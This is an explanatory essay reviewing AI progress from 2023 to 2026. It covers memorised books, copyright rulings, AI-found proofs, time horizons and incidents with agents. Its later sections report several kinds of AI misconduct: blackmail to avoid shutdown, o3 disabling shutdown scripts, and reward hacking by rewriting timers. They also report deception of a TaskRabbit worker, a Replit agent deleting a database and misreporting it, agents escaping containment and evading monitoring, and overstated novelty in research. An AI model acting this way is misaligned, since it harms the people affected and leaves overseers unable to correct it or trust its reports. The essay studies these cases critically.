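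Commercial chatbots have filters meant to prevent this. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) got past them and recovered 97.5% of one book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In tests of four models on the same Harry Potter novel, the longest unbroken near-copies were 9,070 words from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude, 6,337 from xAI's Grok 3 and 821 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that novel is much longer, so 1.3% is still about 3,700 words. The researchers were trying hard to extract books, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary user receives copied text.

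### What the courts made of the copies

On 11 November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple prompts. The law firm CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court found infringement both in storing the lyrics in the model's parameters and in reproducing them in its answers.

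The court based its reasoning partly on the probabilities the model gave the words of the lyrics, which were often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. The court replied that a lasting copy inside the finished model does not serve that purpose. It granted GEMA an injunction, disclosure and damages. The European Audiovisual Observatory cautions that the ruling covers only the nine lyrics in the case and comes from a court of first instance. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026).

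A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* the other way. The two rulings conflict less than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests. Getty argued that copying its photographs during training was enough to make Stable Diffusion an "infringing copy", not that the model's parameters contained them. The judge held that a model which stores no copy cannot be an infringing copy. GEMA, by contrast, had evidence of particular lyrics coming out of a particular model.

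In the United States, three authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, claiming that its models kept compressed copies of their books, much as the artists had claimed about pictures. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup assumed they were right without deciding the question, and still held that the training was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave copies to its users. Anthropic lost on a different point, because it had built its library partly from millions of pirated books, and it later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

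The collage description did little to help creators in court, even when a judge assumed it was partly true. Creators gained more from evidence that a model could reproduce a specific song or that a company had downloaded pirated books.

### Pictures as patchwork

The best scientific support for the collage description came from *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024). Kamb and Ganguli set out to explain why real image generators, unlike perfectly trained ones, make pictures far from any in their training data.

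Kamb and Ganguli traced the difference to two limitations of simple image networks. Such a network works out each part of a picture only from its immediate surroundings. It also applies the same rule to every part, wherever it is in the frame. As the network removes noise, each small area therefore comes to resemble a patch from some training picture, and the area beside it may come to resemble a patch from a different one. They call the result a "patch mosaic". If a picture had 16 areas and each could match any of ten patches, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> possible mosaics, although many would not join up properly.

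The theory predicts individual pictures, which makes it more than a metaphor. Kamb and Ganguli wrote equations for a machine with only these two limitations, adjusted one setting, and compared its pictures with those of trained networks. On four standard collections of small pictures, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

The fit was weaker, at about 0.77, for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Attention seems to turn a jumble of patches into a coherent scene. Stable Diffusion, the product in the lawsuit, has attention and also follows text prompts, so the theory describes it less well than it describes the small networks.

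The artists who said that generators build new pictures out of old ones were therefore closer to the truth than their critics allowed. But they described the system as blending whole pictures, and concluded that it could never go beyond them. A system that combines patches from different pictures can put a cap on a dog that wore none in the original. It may also draw on so many pictures at once that nobody could say whose work the result contains.

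### More sums than any library could hold

Arithmetic gives a simple test of whether a language model can do more than look things up. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, which make about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> ordered pairs. A large training set contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> words. Even if every word were a complete ten-digit sum with its answer, and no sum appeared twice, the training set would cover only about one pair in eight million. A thousand sums picked at random would almost certainly include none that the model had seen, so a model that gets nearly all of them right without a calculator must be working them out.

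Chatbots could not reliably add large numbers in early 2023, as Ted Chiang pointed out, but this limit was not permanent. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish and colleagues trained small language models on adding numbers of up to 20 digits, and the best reached 99% accuracy with 100-digit numbers. The models needed a special way of keeping track of each digit's position, so the skill did not simply appear with more data.

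The addition method taught in schools needs only 200 facts, two for each pair of digits (with and without a carry). A defender of the remix description could fairly say that a model that has learned those facts is recombining them. But if recombining 200 facts gives correct answers to more sums than anyone could write down, then "it only recombines" is no reason to expect a model to fail at any particular task.

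### Looking inside

A correct answer does not show how a network reached it, so some researchers examine the inside of networks to trace the calculation. Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a small network that learned addition modulo 113. Here, numbers wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

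At first it memorised. It got the training pairs right and failed on the others. The researchers kept training it on the same pairs, and thousands of rounds later it began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right too, a delayed jump that the field calls "grokking". Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing:

1. It turns each number into a position on a dial. The number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and the network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
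2. It adds the two angles with a rule from school trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With a single slow dial, the neighbouring answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score to tell the two apart. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds and adds up their scores, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. When the researchers removed the frequencies that correspond to these dials, the network could no longer add.

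Nobody had programmed this method, and the training pairs contained no trigonometry. The network developed it gradually while still relying on memorised answers, then lost those answers because the training penalised large parameters. The network was tiny and trained on only one task, but it shows that copying and calculating can develop in the same system from the same data, so finding one in a model is not evidence against the other.

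The internal workings of large models are much harder to analyze. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One produced a rough total in the nineties, while the other computed only the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. The part that handled a final 6 and a final 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal issue from its volume number, although no one had asked for a sum.

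They also found that the model planned ahead, at least over a few words. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it selected "rabbit" before starting the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model does produce one token at a time, as the 2023 reports explained, but that does not rule out planning further ahead.

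Anthropic was studying its own product, and its researchers admit their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rabbit experiment is more convincing than a description alone, because the researchers changed something inside the model and the output changed as they had predicted.

### Do rewards add new abilities?

Rewards for checkable answers, which developers have used on a large scale since late 2024, weakened the link between a model and its training text. In a common version called GRPO, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024, the model makes several attempts at a problem and software marks them. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its "advantage":

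advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model learns from its own text to favour what worked. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem.

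Yue and colleagues (2025) built on that weakness in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They counted how many problems a model solved at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained by reward did clearly better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with a few hundred. For example, a base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training concentrates on other approaches and that 1% falls to zero, the trained model never solves it. They concluded that the rewards made models more reliable at what they could already do but added no new reasoning.

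Others disputed this within weeks. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model had failed at every attempt. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a base model given hundreds of guesses will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models.

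*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) later gave Yue and colleagues some support. In that experiment, a model proposed ideas for training other models, software ran the ideas, and the results served as the reward. The average idea got better but the best ones did not, because the model settled on simple proposals. The study also tried an evolutionary search, which keeps the best ideas and varies them. This worked better, cutting the time for one standard training task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 within ten rounds.

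The dispute is about which stage of training an ability comes from. Neither side thinks the solutions are copies. A base model that finds a proof once in 256 attempts has still found it, and training with rewards means people no longer have to search through the 255 failures.

### Problems that nobody had solved

As late as November 2025, AI had produced original mathematics, but its advances were modest. A team of mathematicians tried 67 problems with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and software keeps the best. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system made small improvements on the best known result in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the rest. One of the mathematicians thought a specialist could have made any one of the improvements in a few months.

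Six months later an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs grows only barely faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, published by The Decoder in May 2026, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

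By July, someone working with Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture by finding a counterexample in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns formulas built from powers of several variables, which take one point to another. It states that if such a formula stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another formula of the same kind can reverse it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

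The same month, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide the work by about 18 billion billion. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* puts the effort at 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it. In 2023, EPIC had written that chatbots could not "yet" devise novel malware from scratch, wisely leaving open the possibility that they later would.

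On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, though other counts differ slightly. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

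The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on one line, apart from a well-understood family. In August 2026 Claude tried to prove it and failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October an AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip they lie in. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

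He published it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had written beforehand, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

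### How original the results are

The answers do not appear to have been in the training data. For the unit distance problem, the data if anything favoured the wrong answer, since 80 years of papers had repeated Erdős's conjecture. For the Riemann hypothesis, there was no accepted proof to copy. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, which Masullo had shared with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The draft became public only after the announcement, and readers reported problems in it within hours.

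The credit could also belong to the people involved. Alpöge guided Claude for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* contrasted this with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from one prompt. Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). The October results are better evidence that the credit belongs to the model, even though each matters less to mathematics. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is worse evidence. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about where that proof came from, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations.

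It is harder to judge whether the proofs contain new ideas. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics, or a connection nobody has seen. Williams reports that the Riemann proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it has either. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like large-scale recombination. Human experts have already unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

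### Where models still recycled old ideas

The record looks quite different in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

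After Epoch adjusted for the extra time Sol's method took, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models described their methods as more novel than they were and barely acknowledged the existing work that their own reasoning showed they had started from. Two later models probably had the human paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning it. This is very close to what the no-novelty claim predicts.

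Epoch also tested models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to employees, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November that included newer models. None of the six models in that round reached the employee standard, and in research tasks they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise lists a lack of creativity and judgment among current limitations.

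These results deserve some discounting because the invention test covered only one method, and Epoch chose a human paper that had succeeded. Most human attempts to invent a training method also fail, and they go unpublished. The evidence is also changing. In July 2026, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* compared models at speeding up the training of a small image classifier. Two slightly older models mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable added ideas to the best existing method.

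The gap is most likely due to differences in feedback. A proof checker shows immediately and without error whether a proof is valid, so a model can try thousands of routes and keep the one that works. Experiments in AI research are slow, and their results are noisy. Fable 5 reran almost the same experiment "purely to fish for better checkpoints", repeating it until it got a good score by chance. If this explanation is right, models will be original first in areas where software can check the answer, including mathematics, much of programming and some attacks on computer systems. Most of the work of consumer organisations and research institutes can't be checked this way.

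### What is left of the no-novelty claim

The strong form of the no-novelty claim implied that models would fail on problems no person had solved. Models have now solved hundreds of these, so the strong form is false. The memorised novels show only that models sometimes copy. Epoch's tests show that models often recycle ideas even when asked for new ones, but people do that too.

The weak form of the claim, that a model's output draws on patterns learned from earlier work, fits all the evidence here, including the 200 facts of school arithmetic and the 50 years of number theory behind the Riemann proof. Even the most original proof consists of steps that follow known rules, so no result could refute the weak form, and nobody can use it to rule out a danger.

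The Norwegian Consumer Council's 2023 wording, which allowed for "potentially novel" output, is therefore still defensible, but the artists' claim that Stable Diffusion could never go beyond its training pictures is not.

### The dispute over understanding

The same results have not settled whether models understand anything, partly because the critics meant different things by "understand". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning by a speaker's intentions, and someone who uses that definition can accept every result of 2026 without changing their position.

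Other versions of the no-understanding claim can be tested, and the results are mixed. Models can now do long sums. Noam Chomsky and his co-authors argued in 2023 that language models learn impossible languages as readily as real ones. Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small models on English and on distorted versions of it, such as one that puts a verb's ending four words after the verb. The models learned real English better. The original claim was therefore too strong, although the models were the size of GPT-2 and the result does not show that they learn as children do.

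The prediction that models break down when someone rewords a question did better, at least for a while. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems, such as that five of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Those models are old now, but cruder mistakes persist. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that left so little room for answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing.

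The evidence from inside models is also mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a working method for adding 36 and 59, and it reused part of that method when nobody had asked for arithmetic, which is part of what people mean by understanding addition. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which it had not used. It had learned to add and to explain addition from different parts of its training.

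*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, raises the separate objection that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that millions of lines of code give none. This objection concerns what mathematicians get from the proof, so it would stand even if Claude understood every line. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, made the same point when he said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao has called for more credit for what he calls digestion, the work of turning a first proof into one that people can follow and use elsewhere. A model that did this for the Riemann hypothesis would pass most everyday tests of understanding. Alpöge said in November that the written versions so far ran to more than 250,000 pages.

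## Agents and misaligned behaviour, 2023 to 2026

The mathematics of 2026 does not test the claim that models have no agency, because a model can prove a theorem that had gone unproved for 167 years and still do nothing until someone types a request. Evidence can test the behavioural version of the claim, that a model does only what its instructions and design call for. Some evidence against that version already existed when the consumer groups wrote their reports in spring 2023, though it was thin.

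### GPT-4 and the hired worker

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the tests used to assess them. In the card, which is part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that more powerful models might become "agentic", for example by planning far ahead or accomplishing goals that nobody had concretely specified. It added that the word did not imply sentience.

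OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became the independent organisation METR. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this system, given a little money and space on a cloud server, could earn more money, copy itself and avoid being shut down. It could not, though ARC had no access to the final version and could not train the model further for these tasks.

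In a famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

METR's *The TaskRabbit example* describes how much people had contributed:

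- The prompt told the model to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service.
- It supplied a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with $250 on it and a fake name, Mary Brown.
- The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf and described the screen to it.
- When a CAPTCHA blocked the model, it planned to pass the problem to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced this with a hint that the worker could solve it.

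Nobody suggested that the model lie, but it had to pass as Mary Brown, which was already a step towards denying that it was a machine. The scheme failed because the CAPTCHA expired before the model could submit the worker's answer.

The episode is weak evidence of autonomy because people chose the goal, the method and the false name. But the model chose the deception, which contradicts the most literal reading of Claypool and Hunt's sentence about human agency behind "every action and direction". In December 2023 the same testing team published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues). The agents it tested completed only the easiest of 12 tasks related to acquiring resources and self-copying. A consumer group that looked at this evidence in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the models could not yet do much by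 themselves.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR later turned this kind of testing into a measure that it could track over time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person a time *t*, the chance of success is

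p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

A hypothetical model with a horizon of one hour and a *k* of 0.86 has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, since *t*/*h* is then 1. Its chance is 80% on a 12-minute task, about 28% on a three-hour task, and about 14% on an eight-hour task. The gap between its 50% and 80% horizons is typical, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the 80% horizons were about five times shorter.

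A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and the model usually finishes much faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

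| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to around 135 days in the first part of 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It gives the horizon figure for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).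 If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown 600-fold since GPT-4, or a little over nine doublings in about three and a half years.

The time horizons for individual models are rough estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the others, as METR (2026) acknowledged. The difficulty of a tenfold increase also depends on the starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. But the trend is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*,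 ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they come with complete instructions and software can check the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the horizons on this work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's new tasks also support the objection. Its staff asked models to design evaluations for its research and judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

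Even so, models with a time horizon of minutes on messy office work and days on well-specified programming can do far more than the chatbots of 2022. But the time horizon measures only what a model can do when asked. A very capable agent might never do anything it wasn't asked to do, so other experiments are needed to test whether agents act unasked.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

*Agentic Misalignment*, the best known of these studies, tested 16 models from several companies. Aengus Lynch and other researchers published it with Anthropic in June 2025. Each model worked as the email agent of a fictional firm, with a goal such as promoting American industry. From the firm's emails, it learned that an executive called Kyle would shut it down at five o'clock and replace it with a model that had a different goal. It also learned that Kyle was having an affair. The instructions did not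 mention blackmail or tell the model to protect itself.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed him. An explicit instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage made blackmail much less common but did not eliminate it.

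The researchers themselves raised the obvious objection that the scenario was contrived. They had put the affair and the deadline next to each other in a short set of emails and removed most of the harmless alternatives. They also knew of no real case in which a deployed model had done this. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute took the criticism further in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on "scheming" models to the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, and asked for proper controls and less talk of what a model "wants".

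In some runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This complicates the objection that the model was merely playing along with an obvious story, because one would then expect it to blackmail him more often when it wrote that it was in a test.

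The objection does rule out using the 96% figure to forecast how often an office assistant will blackmail someone. But the behavioural version of the no-agency claim is universal, so one good counter-example refutes it. Even if the model was imitating the plot of a thriller, in which blackmail often follows such emails, it still sent the blackmail letter, and the imitation makes little difference to Kyle.

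### Cheating and switching off the switch

Other evidence comes from more routine tasks. In June 2025 METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on programming tests. When told to make a program run faster, for example, o3 rewrote the timer so that the program only seemed fast. It cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 on a larger set of mostly simpler tasks. METR thought the rate might be higher on the research tasks because the models could see the scoring code. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether it had done what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times.

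A model rewarded in training for passing automatic checks can either do the work or tamper with the check, and if tampering sometimes succeeds, the model learns to do it. The consumer groups could have recognised this as misalignment without believing in conscious machines. No developer wanted this result, and METR's staff had not asked for it. METR now has people look for such cheating before it publishes a time horizon.

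In another 2025 experiment, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. o3 disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 did so in 7 of 100.

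Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, objected that o3 had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let itself be switched off. When they added a sentence saying that the shutdown took priority even if problems remained, o3 stopped resisting. This is strong evidence against the idea that o3 was afraid of dying, but weaker evidence against the worry about control, since users often give conflicting instructions without noticing. Palisade's later tests, which included newer models, confirmed that the wording mattered a great deal, but some models still interfered with the shutdown after being clearly told not to.

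The experiments thus give little support to the idea of a machine with a secret purpose. The models' aims came from a system prompt, a set of maths problems or a habit that training had rewarded, but the models chose the means themselves. That is enough to make the behavioural version of the no-agency claim unsafe for anyone who has to rely on a model.

### Incidents in use

In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing without permission. It also told Lemkin, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones. Nobody had wanted the deletion, but it looks more like a mistake than the pursuit of a goal, and stricter limits on the agent's access would have prevented it.

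The cases of 2026 were larger. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a report by *MIT Technology Review* on revelations over the summer that swarms of agents built by leading firms had escaped the environments meant to contain them and disrupted parts of the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge. That lack of knowledge bears on the behavioural claim, because a company that does not know what its agents are doing can hardly have directed them to do it, although it did decide to build them and to run them with too little supervision.

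OpenAI has published a report on a breach of its own research infrastructure. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which links to the report, the breach happened on 19 July 2026 during an evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI describes the access as unauthorised and lists the case among its "misalignment reports". If ExploitGym is a hacking exercise, as its name suggests, the task involved hacking, but OpenAI's own systems were not an intended target.

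The system cards of late 2026 describe smaller failures in more detail. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and was in some cases better at evading monitoring.

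An agent that does not report a missing file will seldom hurt anyone much. But a person who delegates a week's work to an agent cannot check every step and depends on an honest account at the end, so these omissions matter more as agents take on longer tasks.

### Hacking by people with AI tools

Many of the alarming stories of autumn 2026 were different because a person intended the harm. EPIC wrote in May 2023 that chatbots could not "yet" develop novel malware from scratch but would soon help hackers with little skill. The first claim was accurate. OpenAI's outside experts had found that GPT-4 could explain some security flaws but performed poorly at building attacks that exploited them. They found it more useful for drafting deceptive emails.

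In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had told Claude that they were testing defences for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented login details. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

A year later such attacks had become common. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in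 the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). The daily rate was at least seven times higher than in the spring, but the regulator only suspects that AI was involved in many of the breaches. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

The NCSC thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. EPIC's forecast about unskilled hackers has therefore proved more accurate than its worry about unprecedented malware, although the discovery of new weaknesses in cryptography by models in 2026 suggests that the worry was only premature.

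All of this hacking is consistent with the claim that AI has no agency. People chose the victims and profited from the break-ins, and a group that denied AI any agency could have predicted all of it, as EPIC largely did. The distinction between human misuse and agent misbehaviour also matters for policy, because police can arrest a hacker and a company can close the hacker's account, but neither step helps when an honest customer's agent deletes the wrong database.

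### Who answers for an autonomous machine

In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese version of an opinion article for *MIT Technology Review*, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued that the same summer's hacking incidents were failures of security and that companies were again blaming their products. They argued that the phrase "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the company to the product. What appears to be a Turkish version, bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), adds that such language also advertises the product as superhuman. Gebru went further in an October interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), and accused the companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape new rules in their own favour when existing law could already hold them liable.

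The worry that companies will blame their AI systems to avoid responsibility has a basis. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about refunds. In the case that followed, which a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot had very little autonomy, so a company can evidently try this defence without relying on theories about rogue AI.

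But the tribunal's answer would hold even if the chatbot were autonomous. An employer often has to pay for damage that an employee does at work, even though employees make their own decisions. In many places the owner of a dangerous dog is liable for its bites precisely because dogs act by themselves. Responsibility for an action is separate from what produced it, so a company can be fully responsible for something that no one there intended.

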